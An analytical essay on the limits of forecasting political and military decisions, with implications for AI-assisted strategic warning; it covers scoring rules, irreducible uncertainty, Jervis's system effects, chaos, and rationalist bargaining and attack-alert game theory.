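# How far political decisions can be foreseen, and what that means for AI strategic warning

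## What strategic warning is and what limits a forecast

Strategic warning is notice that a rival may take a major hostile or disruptive step, given early enough for leaders to change policy or prepare. It became a specialized field in the late 1940s, when Cold War threats, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin, led American analysts to list what countries tend to do before they go to war, such as moving units from their home bases or requisitioning transport for the army. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks an interagency Watch Committee was meeting to review such signs, and it lasted 25 years. Grabo, who spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, recounts this history in *Warning Intelligence*, a short guide from 1987.

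Governments now hope that artificial intelligence will help with strategic warning. How much it can help depends on how much of a rival's conduct anyone could foresee, with any tool. People discussing that question tend to misunderstand each other unless they first agree on a few terms and a little arithmetic.

Tactical warning comes later than strategic warning. In Grabo's usage, it means that an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are already moving and can't be recalled. By then commanders have a little time to react, but political leaders have almost no time to think. A 2017 US defense handbook gives rough lead times of months to years for strategic warning, days to weeks for "operational" warning, and hours or less for tactical warning. Proctor (2024) reprints those definitions in *The Warning Renaissance*, mainly to argue against them. Davis (2003), a CIA veteran, had distinguished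 tactical from strategic warning by subject instead: tactical warning concerns a particular incident, with its perpetrator, target and timing, and strategic warning concerns a change in the general level of danger.

Proctor would drop both terms, partly because offices can use the timelines to claim work or to avoid it. An office responsible for warnings six months to two years ahead can ignore anything outside that range. This is a fair objection to fixed time periods, but a weaker one to a definition that bases "early enough" on what leaders would have to do. A navy can leave port in days, but a government that needs a new research program has to start it years ahead.

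A warning also differs from a forecast. A forecast is a probability for a stated event by a stated date, and it is good if it is accurate. A warning has to reach someone with the power to act and convince them. The US Department of Defense's directive on its warning system, *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), begins its definition of warning with "a communication and acknowledgment of dangers". By that wording, a report nobody reads is not a warning. Davis puts limiting damage ahead of predictive accuracy as the goal of warning.

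Pearl Harbor shows how the two aims can part. Had American analysts judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack there, Grabo thinks, the judgment would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed. As a forecast, 10% means that the attack probably won't come. As a warning it would have been ample. (A government that moved its fleet at every 10% would, if the figure were right, do so nine times in ten for nothing.)

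Warning analysts still have to estimate probabilities. Much of the literature that Proctor surveys favors talking about possibilities instead. Grabo rejects the version of that idea in which analysts always present the worst case, because an agency that did so would soon lose its credibility. She argues that every warning judgment is an assessment of probability, however the analyst words it. The accuracy of that assessment therefore matters, although it is only one part of warning.

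### What there is to know about a rival

Analysts usually break a threat into capability, what a rival is able to do, and intention, what it means to do. They have much better evidence on whether tank divisions have left their barracks and taken on fuel, which is a matter of capability, than on whether the leadership will send them across the border, which is a matter of intention. Grabo points out that a government needs to take very few political steps before it attacks, and that the steps it does take are often ambiguous. Its behavior before one operation may also be little guide to its behavior before the next. Moscow hid its purpose when it shipped missiles to Cuba in 1962, but was open about its alarm at the reforms in Prague before it invaded in 1968. Capability is still some evidence of intention, because states don't normally make sudden, massive and disruptive military preparations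 in a crisis without considering using them.

Intelligence officers also distinguish secrets, which are facts that someone knows and hides, from mysteries, which are matters that nobody has yet decided. Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, gave a US commission on intelligence an example of each, not long after chairing the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates American intelligence estimates. The size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile, was a secret that a spy could steal. Whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later was a mystery that no spy could resolve, because Yeltsin himself didn't know. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, draw much the same distinction. Nobody could say for certain how the war in Afghanistan would end, whereas the state of Iran's nuclear program was a definite fact that American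 analysts could not find out.

Capabilities are mostly secrets. Intentions are mysteries until the leader decides, and then they become secrets. A 1992 task force on warning, which Proctor quotes, observed that a foreign leader's intentions are often not fixed while a crisis is taking shape, so intelligence "cannot easily anticipate decisions that the subject actors themselves have not yet made".

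This is a particular problem for strategic warning because the earlier a government wants warning, the more likely it is that no decision has been made yet, and the less a well-placed spy can add. Nye thought that much of the best work on mysteries came from open sources, including journalism.

### How to score a forecast

Arguments about foresight tend to rely on anecdotes, and both sides have plenty. Researchers avoid this problem by scoring many forecasts against what happened. Five terms recur in their work.

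| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases | 5 invasions after 50 troop build-ups: 10% |
| Brier score | The squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions; lower is better | A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 events given 30%, about 30 happen |
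| Resolution | The ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not | An average of 40% on the events that happened and 5% on the rest; a forecaster who always says 10% has none |
| AUC | Area under the curve of true detections against false alarms; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation | At 0.8, a randomly chosen war had the higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-war 80 times in 100 |

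A base rate needs a time span. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give an example in which nuclear war has a 1% chance each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63.4%.

Counting how often analysts are right, the "batting average" that intelligence writers talk about, rewards them for sounding surer than they are, as Friedman and Zeckhauser show. Take an analyst in spring 2012 who thinks it 60% likely that Bashar al-Assad will keep power in Syria through the year. If her employer counts hits, she does best by flatly predicting that he stays, for an expected score of 0.6. If she instead gets points equal to the probability she gave to what happened, reporting 60% gets her 0.6 if he stays and 0.4 if he goes. Her expected score is then 0.52, so she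 still does better by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she would expect 0.40 if she claimed certainty and 0.24 if she reported 60%, which is the lowest expected score she can get.

The Brier score has a weakness when events are rare. If 10% of crises end in war, someone who always forecasts 0%, and so never warns of anything, scores 0.10, only slightly worse than the 0.09 scored by someone who always forecasts 10%. The gap is small because the score penalizes a given error equally in both directions, but a government would not treat a missed war and a false alarm as equal. Assessments of warning should therefore consider resolution and AUC too.

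### The accuracy ceiling

Even a perfect forecaster gets a bad score sometimes. Let the true chance of an event be p, and let the forecaster say q. With chance p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With chance 1 − p it doesn't, and the penalty is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term on the right is zero when the forecaster gives the true chance. The first term, the irreducible uncertainty, is the forecast error that remains even then. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0196 for a 2% risk, and it is zero only when the event is certain or impossible.

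Now take many questions, whose true chances average out at the base rate b. The best possible score is the average of p(1 − p), which is b minus the average of p². And the average of p² equals b² plus the variance of the true chances, that is, how widely they spread around b. So

best possible score = b(1 − b) − variance of p

A forecaster who gives the base rate every time scores b(1 − b). Knowing more about each crisis can improve that score by at most the variance in risk across crises. If every crisis carried the same risk, that variance would be zero and nobody could beat the base rate.

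Suppose the base rate is 10%, and half the cases carry a 2% risk and half carry 18%. A forecaster who guesses 10% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The true risks each lie 0.08 from the average, so their variance is 0.0064, and a forecaster who knows each case's risk has an expected score of 0.09 − 0.0064 = 0.0836. This is the accuracy ceiling for these questions, meaning the best (lowest) expected score any forecaster could reach on them with a given body of information. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so their expected scores differ only because the second has better resolution.

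A 7% improvement can be valuable, but people misread such scores because it looks tiny. In 1,000 of these crises there would be about 100 wars, 90 in the riskier half and 10 in the safer half. Most defense ministries would pay a lot to know which half is which. Yet the riskier half would also contain about 410 crises that ended without war, and no amount of further thought would tell them apart from the 90. This ideal forecaster's AUC is only about 0.72.

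*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) expresses the same logic as the share of the initial variance in outcomes that remains once one knows all there is to know about the cases. The share is near 0 when differences between the cases explain almost everything and near 1 when luck does. Here the remaining variance is 0.0836 out of an initial 0.09, a share of 0.93, so luck accounts for most of the variance even though one group of crises is nine times as dangerous as the other.

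All of this depends on an event's "true chance", which varies with what the forecaster can see. Suppose that in each of the 18% crises the leader has already decided, for war in 18 cases out of 100 and against it in 82. A forecaster who knew the decision would give a probability near 1 or 0 and get a score near 0. An outsider who sees only the troops can do no better than forecast 18% each time, for an expected score of 0.1476. The outsider may be just as able, and is forecasting the same crises on the same day.

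*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) describes the mechanism using a table with one column for each thing the forecaster has measured. A forecaster who uses a table with fewer columns unintentionally averages over all the values in the missing ones. The outsider's 18% is such an average, and so is the 10% from the forecaster who can't tell the risky crises from the safe ones.

Knowing what leaders have decided does not make a forecast quite certain, because they may change their minds. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings that reached the Dutch came from the deputy head of German military intelligence. Grabo counts these warnings as valid when issued, even though the attack did not come on the predicted day.

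A claim that an event is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies what the forecaster knew and how far ahead they were forecasting. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) goes further, arguing that nobody can declare anything predictable or unpredictable in open and changing systems, because new data keep making it possible to remove error that looked irreducible. That seems right as a caution against declaring permanent limits. But a fixed body of information, such as the public record a month before an invasion, still limits how accurate a forecast can be, and most disputes about warning concern this kind of limit.

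### Chance, missing information and lack of skill

People who insist that nobody could have seen a war coming may mean that it depended on chance, that the necessary information was out of reach, or that forecasters lacked skill, but they often don't say which.

Forecast error comes from chance when the leader has not decided, or when the outcome depends on events that have yet to happen. Better spies and analysts do not reduce this error. Error comes from missing information when an answer exists but somebody is hiding it. The question of where Osama bin Laden was had a correct answer throughout the ten-year search, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note, but American officials were still unsure of it when President Obama authorized the raid. Error comes from lack of skill when the forecaster has the evidence but draws the wrong probability from it, and the (q − p)² term measures this error. An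 outsider who put 40% on each of the 18% crises would add about 0.048 to an expected score of 0.148, making it a third worse. Training or software could in principle eliminate all of that added error.

In a narrow enough setting, researchers can measure the shortfall in skill on its own. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* does this for how people perceive and produce random sequences, a problem small enough that researchers can search every possible predictive model for the best one. The leading economic theories explained only about 13 to 15% of the variation that the best model could explain. The rest can't be attributed to chance or missing data, because the benchmark already accounts for both.

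Nobody can run that search for wars, because there are too few of them and they differ too much. A record of forecasts and outcomes will reveal bad calibration and which of two forecasters did better on the same questions, but not whether the remaining error came from chance or from a secret order that had already been written. Finding that out requires the other side's archives or a defector.

What limits a forecast determines which spending on warning can help. Software that weighs the available evidence better than people do makes up for a lack of skill, and if it also reads what no staff has time to read, it supplies some information they would have missed. Agents and satellites are used to find what a rival hides. Governments can only prepare for what depends on chance. Davis compares this to a homeowner who can't know when a burglar will come but can still fit good locks and outdoor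 lights. Davis also cites scholars who hold that a prepared government with no notice of a particular attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared one that had notice.

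## The case that political systems defeat prediction

Some scholars doubt that better spies or analysts could improve political forecasts much, because political outcomes depend on reactions to reactions that nobody can trace in advance. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who spent much of his career studying how governments misread one another, made the fullest case for this doubt in *System Effects* (1997). The book applies ideas from ecology, engineering and medicine to diplomacy and war.

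Jervis calls something a system if a change in some of its parts, or in the relations between them, produces changes elsewhere, and if the whole behaves in ways that its parts do not. In *Coping with the Bounds*, a collection on complexity and warfare that reprints part of his argument, he points out that even if democracies never fight each other today, a world made up entirely of democracies might not be peaceful, because opposition to autocracies may be what unites them now.

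### From a dropped treaty to a world war

In a system, many effects are indirect and delayed. Jervis takes several examples from German diplomacy before the First World War. In 1890 Germany dropped its Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, which simplified its diplomacy, as the Kaiser had wanted. Russia then turned to France, which left Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary, a weaker and less stable ally. In 1902 German leaders hoped that Britain's new alliance with Japan would spoil British relations with France and with Russia, Japan's rival. Instead, the alliance made the British public less afraid of foreign ties, which eased the way to agreements with France and Russia. Japan, sure of Britain's goodwill, fought and beat Russia, and the defeat effectively ended the Russian threat to British India that had kept Britain and Russia apart.

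Some effects also feed back on their causes. Jack Snyder, a colleague of Jervis's at Columbia, reviews this part of the theory in Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022). Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when states band together against a country that has grown too strong. Positive feedback adds to the change, as when one conquest makes the next easier. Germany was caught in a loop before 1914. Its exposed position in the middle of Europe encouraged militarism and an offensive war plan, which made Europe more dangerous for everyone, including Germany. Snyder also repeats an old joke that the balance of power worked best on July 31, 1914, the day before Germany declared war on Russia, because the alliances had lined up against each other as balance-of-power theory would predict.

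Jervis then describes three kinds of interaction, each of which makes prediction harder. All of them appear in the crisis of July 1914.

*Results cannot be predicted by looking at each action separately.* After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia, and Russia mobilized to protect it. Germany's plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed. Historians still argue about how much of this Berlin wanted. But nobody studying only Austria's quarrel with Serbia could have predicted that British troops would soon be fighting in Belgium.

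*Strategies depend on the strategies of others.* German leaders backed Austria partly in the hope that Russia would give way, as it had in 1909 over Austria's annexation of Bosnia. Russia's choice depended on what it expected from France. Jervis thinks this kind of guessing explains many military surprises. A state concludes that an attack by some route can't succeed, so it leaves the route unguarded, and the enemy works especially hard to make the attack succeed.

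*Behavior changes the environment.* Because Russia had backed down in 1909, it was less willing to do so again. Jervis's own example is Hitler, who saw Britain and France give in at Munich in 1938 and expected them to do the same over Poland a year later. But Munich had changed both countries, and it had also changed Poland, whose foreign minister had seen what happened to Czechoslovakia. Feeling safe can also change behavior. Drivers speed up on a road they believe is safe, and Jervis suggests that the easing of Anglo-German tension after 1911 may have misled both countries into thinking they could risk dangerous tactics in 1914.

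This is a persuasive account of how the war came about, but Jervis wrote it knowing how the story ends. Snyder's treatment of arms races shows why that matters. An arms race that ends in a peaceful stalemate looks like negative feedback, with each side holding the other in check, while one that ends in war looks like positive feedback, a spiral. A minister in the middle of an arms race would want to know which kind it is, but can't tell from the theory until the race is over.

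### The domino theory paradox

People, unlike planets and molecules, can also learn a theory about themselves and act on it. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, sees this as the main reason social systems are harder to predict than natural ones, and illustrates it with Jervis's discussion of the domino theory.

According to the domino theory, a government that shows weakness on one issue gets a reputation for weakness, so its rivals push harder on others and one loss leads to a string of them. American leaders used the theory to justify the war in Vietnam. Jervis describes a "domino theory paradox", in which leaders who believe the theory act in ways that falsify it. A government that believes the theory and has just made a concession will hurry to shore up its other commitments, by sending troops or making new promises. It then avoids further losses, and the theory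 looks false. If the government had not believed the theory, it might have done nothing and suffered the losses the theory predicts.

Countries have sometimes fallen one after another, as the domino theory predicts. Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland all fell to Hitler while British leaders believed his ambitions were limited, according to an essay in *The New York Review of Books*. This roughly fits the paradox, since Neville Chamberlain's government didn't believe in the domino theory until late.

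The paradox makes the historical record hard to use. We can't tell how dangerous a first loss is by counting how often one led to a second, because the count mixes cases where leaders reacted in alarm with cases where they did nothing. Likewise, if a government heeds a warning and moves its troops, and the rival then calls off the attack, the warning goes into the record as a false alarm.

Still, the paradox doesn't make behavior unpredictable. A forecaster who knows that leaders believe in dominoes can predict that they will reinforce the next one. Scott Page, who builds mathematical models of complex systems, makes a similar argument against Jervis in a 1998 review of *System Effects*. He notes that the book's last chapter describes many leaders who see trouble coming and avert it. Dutch politicians, for instance, knew that their divided society could break apart and took steps to prevent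 it. Jervis advises others to do the same, partly by pairing actions, as President Truman did when he fired General MacArthur but adopted the general's policies. Page objects that this advice assumes leaders know what will happen next, even though Jervis argues in the rest of the book that they cannot know this.

### Mistaken ideas and the advantage of hindsight

The journal *Critical Review* devoted an issue to Jervis's book in 2012, and some contributors thought the obstacles to prediction were more fundamental than Jervis had allowed. The journal's founder, Jeffrey Friedman (not the Friedman who wrote with Zeckhauser), introduced the collection, later republished as *Societal Complexity System Effects and the Problem of Prediction*. Friedman argues that ideas are the main source of unpredictability. Actors do what seems necessary given how they interpret the situation and how they expect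 others to respond, and they are often wrong about both. An outsider can't predict their mistakes if those mistakes rest on information the outsider lacks, or on a different interpretation of the same information. Scholars and advisers are just as likely to be wrong as the actors they observe.

Jervis gives two examples in which the side that understood the situation better made the worse forecast. American officials didn't expect Japan to attack Pearl Harbor, or the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba, because they believed the United States would defeat either move in the end. Jervis thinks they were right about that, and that Tokyo and Moscow judged the situation less accurately.

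Friedman allows that ideas have causes. Someone who knew everything that had shaped a leader's mind could in principle predict what the leader would think, but nobody will ever know that much. His argument rests partly on missing information, so it would apply less to a government that could read the leader's mail or question the advisers. Mistakes also follow some patterns, such as the tendency to see what one expects to see, and Jervis's best-known earlier work was about these patterns. A forecaster can't say which particular error a dictator will make, but can reasonably think there is more than a small chance that a dictator surrounded by flatterers will underrate an enemy.

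The legal theorist Richard Posner argues in the same collection that people can usually find the right answer to a complex problem in international relations afterwards, but can't predict it. The more unusual an event is, the less likely anyone is to foresee it. Posner therefore thinks Jervis may have contributed more to history than to any predictive social science.

Political events can be easier to explain afterwards than to predict. A historian of 1914 knows which of the many frictions mattered, while an analyst in 1913 had to give some weight to all of them, including many that came to nothing. But such explanations are hard to check. The economist Steven Durlauf raises this problem in a review of Jervis's *System Effects*. Jervis argues that American success in conventional fighting in Vietnam drove the North to the guerrilla tactics that won it the war. Durlauf thinks close study of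 the war makes this account convincing. In his view, its resemblance to some formal system adds nothing, and an analyst who had known all about such systems in advance might well have reached the same conclusions.

### Small causes and growing errors

Interactions can make a system unpredictable even when no human choices are involved. More than a century ago, the mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that the motion of only three bodies, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, has no exact solution. Jervis notes that astronomers can predict lunar eclipses thousands of years ahead, but not millions.

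Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, ran into the same problem in 1961. He wanted to look again at part of a computer simulation of the weather, so he restarted it with numbers from an earlier printout, which gave three decimal places where the computer had used six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then drifted away. The gap doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month the two runs no longer looked alike.

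A short calculation shows why better measurement gives so little help. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error e, that the error doubles at each step, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size L. After n steps the error is e × 2ⁿ, so the forecast lasts for

n = log₂(L/e)

steps. Measuring ten times better divides e by 10, which adds log₂10, or about 3.3, to n. The gain is 3.3 steps whether the forecast used to last five steps or fifty. Ten more steps require measurements about a thousand times better, and the ten after that require another factor of a thousand. Lorenz's rounding error was roughly one part in ten thousand. The formula gives it about 13.3 doublings before it is as big as the quantities themselves, which at four days each comes to 53 days.

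Small accidents often contribute to political events. Franz Ferdinand's assassin got a clear shot because the archduke's driver had taken a wrong turn. If such accidents can decide whether a continent goes to war, even expensive improvements in intelligence might extend warning only a little.

As with weather, growing errors limit how far ahead political events can be forecast, but the limit differs from one question to another. The science writer George Johnson, in *Coping with the Bounds*, gives the example of Comet Hale-Bopp. Astronomers knew long in advance that it would pass closest to the Sun on April 1, 1997, but nobody could say whether clouds would hide it that night in a given part of the country. Some political events can also be dated long in advance, such as fixed-date elections and the expiry of treaties.

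The analogy with weather is weak in other respects. Meteorologists have measured how fast errors grow in their equations for the atmosphere. There are no such equations for a cabinet, and nobody knows how long a political "step" lasts, so the figure of 3.3 steps illustrates the argument but can't be used to calculate how far ahead anyone can foresee a war. It also isn't clear that political errors usually grow, because people notice disturbances and correct for them. Most assassinations, for example, don't start wars. Jervis himself thinks the Cuban missile crisis stayed peaceful partly because both sides feared war and took care. But politics is harder to predict than weather in one respect, because a government can read a prediction about itself and decide to prove it wrong.

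Meteorologists deal with the chaotic atmosphere by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting points and reporting the share of runs that end in rain. The resulting probabilities can be good despite the chaos, and forecasters can check them every day. Wars are far rarer, so political forecasters get much less practice and learn much more slowly whether their probabilities are any good.

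### What interdependence does not prove

Durlauf's main reply to Jervis is that economists have long dealt with interdependence, and that interdependent systems are often still predictable. Economists distinguish structural equations, which describe how each actor responds to the others, from reduced-form equations, which give the result once everyone has responded. A variable's effect can even have opposite signs in the two.

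Take a simple arms race. A country's security s equals its own arms x minus its rival's arms y. The rival keeps a basic force c and adds one and a half divisions for every division it faces. The structural equations are

s = x − y and y = c + 1.5x

Looking only at the first, the country would expect each new division to raise its security by 1. Putting the second into the first gives the reduced form,

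s = −c − 0.5x

so each new division lowers its security by 0.5. This is an unintended consequence of just the kind Jervis describes, and anyone who knows the two equations can predict it exactly. Many of Jervis's cases, Durlauf argues, come from failing to consider all the causes of people's behavior. They don't require anything exotic.

Durlauf also finds mathematical errors in the book. Jervis wrongly claims that positive feedback makes a system nonlinear, meaning that its output is not proportional to its inputs. Nonlinearity also doesn't prevent forecasting. Durlauf mentions the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes such as war, which adds up risk factors and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. In the common logistic version, one more unit of risk raises one country's probability of war from 2% to about 5% and another's from 50% to about 73%. The same increase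 in risk has very different effects in the two countries, but the model still gives a probability for each.

This reply works well against the claim that interdependence alone defeats prediction. It is weaker against the claim that behavior changes the environment, because the arms-race example depends on the figure of 1.5 staying constant. In 1982, Argentina's rulers correctly saw that Britain's navy was in decline and that many countries sympathized with their claim to the Falkland Islands, but their invasion changed the existing relationships. According to Jervis, they overlooked that invading would unite the British and turn the issue, for everyone else, from colonialism to the use of force.

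Page adds that feedback alone doesn't make a system complex, since anyone can predict which toy domino will fall next. A system becomes complex when people can't work out where their interactions are heading and keep finding and exploiting patterns, which creates new ones. Page thinks it may be possible to predict which sorts of pattern will last in such a system, though Page doesn't expect exact predictions. By 2012 Page was more hopeful. In the *Critical Review* collection, Andrea Jones-Rooy and Page argue that advances since Jervis's book make it easier to untangle a system and predict sets of likely outcomes. They draw on models of networks, tipping points and many interacting individuals.

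A set of likely outcomes would be useful to a government if it ruled some outcomes out. But the cases discussed include the American housing bubble, the rescue of some financial firms but not Lehman Brothers in 2008, and the absence of an Arab Spring in China. All of these outcomes were known at the time of writing, so the cases are good examples of explanation rather than prediction, and Posner would have no trouble accepting them.

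Monteiro takes a middle position, arguing that scholars can't trace every effect of an action but can ask whether, on average, it is more likely than not to produce a given result. To do so, they have to hold some interactions fixed while they study others. The answer will be a tendency with exceptions, which is also what a probability expresses.

Jervis never quite settled how far political systems defeat prediction. The part of Jervis's argument that appears in *Coping with the Bounds* concludes that systems limit how far "complete and deterministic theories are possible", but that studying systems opens up new ways to act effectively. In *System Effects Revisited* (2012), a contribution to the symposium, Jervis wrote that system effects "often" stand in the way of simple explanations and "can frustrate" leaders who try to predict the results of their actions. Those words allow for many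 cases in which prediction works. Four years later, in a passage that Robert Trager quotes in the *Tribute*, Jervis called the future "probably unknowable" because it depends in part on the thinking and behavior of important people.

Much of Jervis's evidence also shows leaders failing to foresee the consequences of their own actions, sometimes over decades, whereas strategic warning usually means judging whether a rival will take one particular step in the coming months. Argentina's rulers badly misjudged what would follow from seizing the Falklands, but Britain might still have been able to judge how likely they were to try. Their misjudgment does mean that Britain couldn't rule out an invasion just because it would be a mistake.

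### Undetermined outcomes can still have probabilities

An undetermined outcome, one that could still go either way, can have a useful probability. The imaginary crises in the previous section, for example, had risks of 2% and 18%. A skeptic who claims that forecasting is futile has to show either that nobody can tell the riskier crises from the safer ones, or that the risks change so fast that past experience misleads.

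Few skeptics claim that nobody can tell likely political events from unlikely ones. In *Why prediction is pointless*, Collins (2016) largely sympathizes with the "radical skeptics" described in Philip Tetlock's work on expert judgment. Even they concede that it took no expertise to know that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s. Anyone who concedes this, and who would have given the Balkans a higher probability of war, already has some resolution, meaning some ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. The dispute is over how much resolution is possible on hard questions, where informed people disagree.

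Jervis's work gives more support to the idea that risks shift. By the summer of 1939, Britain and France had let Hitler have his way over the Rhineland, Austria and Czechoslovakia. An analyst relying on that record would have predicted that they would do so again over Poland. The prediction would have been wrong because those earlier retreats had helped to change British and French minds. Forecasting from a base rate means assuming that the next case will resemble the previous ones, but in politics the previous cases may themselves make the next one different.

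But Britain had made its change in policy public in March 1939, when it guaranteed Poland's independence, and an analyst who read the newspapers had grounds for moving well away from the base rate. Only a record of scored forecasts can show whether analysts in that position generally move far enough, and in the right direction. Tetlock, Horowitz and Herrmann took up this question in the 2012 symposium, asking whether systems thinkers should accept the limits on forecasting or try to extend them.

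The forecast's time horizon matters at least as much. Nobody in 1890 could have predicted the war of 1914 from the end of the Reinsurance Treaty. By July 31, 1914, when the stock exchanges in London and New York closed, a forecaster could easily have given war a high probability, but governments had almost no time left to change course. Strategic warning has to come somewhere between those dates, and Jervis's argument does not establish how long before a war a forecast becomes useful.

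## The case that secrecy and disbelief defeat warning

Jervis's argument about complexity would apply even if every government published its plans. A separate argument for pessimism starts from the fact that governments keep their plans secret. In one version, rivals hide what forecasters most need to know. A government planning an attack wants as little time as possible between the first clear sign and the first shot, and unlike a storm, it can conceal itself and choose the least defended target. In another version, governments receive good warnings and don't believe them.

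### Why governments hide what could prevent a war

War is expensive and usually ends in some kind of settlement, so both sides would have done better to agree on that settlement at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fight instead.

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the stake be 1, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that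 the states can divide what they are quarreling over, and that their leaders don't prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain half.

The range disappears if both sides are optimistic enough. If each feels sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 will satisfy them both. If each puts its chances at 75%, each would want at least $55, and the total of $110 is still too much. At 65%, each would want at least $45, so they could make a deal.

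Fearon argues that even rational governments can't resolve a disagreement like this by sharing what they know, because each has reasons to mislead the other. A government may exaggerate its strength or resolve to get better terms. It may conceal its strength if it is planning a first strike. It may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

Talk alone therefore carries little information. If A grabbed less whenever B sounded tough, B would always sound tough, and A would learn nothing from it. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but a bluffing Russia would have said much the same, and Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

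Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan could hardly prove its strength without giving away how it meant to fight. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, because Japanese intelligence had studied Russia's forces in the region closely, while the Russians knew little about Japan's untested army. If Russian leaders had shared his estimate, they might have conceded more.

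A state can make itself believed by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputations. Fearon points out that these steps work partly because they create a real risk of war. The most trustworthy evidence of a rival's resolve therefore tends to appear once the crisis is already dangerous, which makes early warning harder.

### War "in the error term"

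Erik Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concludes from Fearon's theory that the causes of particular wars lie in the error term, the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables don't account for. He argues that the two sides' bargain already reflects whatever both can see. If A learns that B has grown stronger, A offers B better terms, and the new strength changes the settlement instead of causing a war. War comes when one side underestimates the least that the other will accept, and a rational government makes that mistake only because of things it can't see. Gartzke compares such a government to an archer who has already corrected for the wind, so that whatever still makes the arrow miss is peculiar to that shot.

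On this view, researchers can do well at ruling wars out, because most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel or no means of fighting. They may also learn to predict crises, but their forecasts of which crises will become wars would be "little better than the naive predictions of random chance".

Gartzke supported this with a numerical example that turned out to contain a mistake. State A demands some share d of $100 and would pay $20 to fight. State B's cost of fighting is known only to B, and A thinks it equally likely to be anything from $0 to $C. Each would win a war half the time, so B fights if d is more than $50 plus its own cost. Gartzke calculated a 50% chance of war. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the figure. A knows that a greedy demand may start a war that A would also have to pay for, so it asks for a little less. Its best demand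 is

d = 40 + C/2

and B fights if its cost is below d − 50, which gives

chance of war = (d − 50)/C = 1/2 − 10/C

If C is $50, A demands $65 and the chance of war is 30%. If C is $25, A demands $52.50 and the chance is 10%. If C is $20 or less, the chance of war is zero.

This correction matters for forecasting because it makes the risk depend on things a forecaster might be able to estimate, instead of being a flat 50% in every such crisis. A forecaster who could tell crises with a 30% risk from those with a 10% risk would do slightly better than one who used the base rate. Coletta and Gartzke were more struck by how hard it would be to measure the costs of war well enough to test the theory at all.

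Gartzke's argument also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If leaders are consistently biased, an outsider who knows the bias can predict better than they do. Fearon had already made this point in his dissertation, and such an outsider could also use the mistaken ideas that Friedman emphasizes whenever those ideas follow a pattern. A third government with good sources in both capitals might also know more than either of them. In the example, B knows its own costs all along, so A's uncertainty is about a secret, which a spy could steal. Gartzke accepts that someone with access to what the two sides are hiding might be able to predict the war.

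### A game of attack and alert

A state planning a surprise attack has a further reason to be hard to predict, because the attack works only if the victim isn't ready. A small game shows how this limits forecasting. The defender chooses whether to go on alert, and the attacker chooses whether to strike. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker strikes | Attacker waits |
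|---|---|---|
| Defender on alert | −2, −5 | −1, 0 |
| Defender not on alert | −10, +5 | 0, 0 |

If both sides make definite choices, one of them can always gain by switching. If the attacker were sure to strike, the defender would go on alert. The attacker would then prefer to wait, the defender would end the alert to avoid the burden, and the attacker would once more prefer to strike. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to act unpredictably.

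Let s be the chance of a strike. Going on alert gives the defender −2s − (1 − s), and staying off alert gives −10s. If one were better, the defender would always choose it and the attacker could exploit that, so in equilibrium the two must be equal:

−1 − s = −10s, so s = 1/9

By the same reasoning, the defender's chance r of being on alert must make striking worth the same to the attacker as waiting, so 5(1 − r) − 5r = 0 and r = 1/2.

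An outsider who knows every number in the table can therefore do no better than give an attack a probability of 1/9, or 11%. The expected Brier score is 1/9 × 8/9, or about 0.10, which is the same score as always forecasting the base rate across many such crises. The forecaster has no resolution and an AUC of 0.5.

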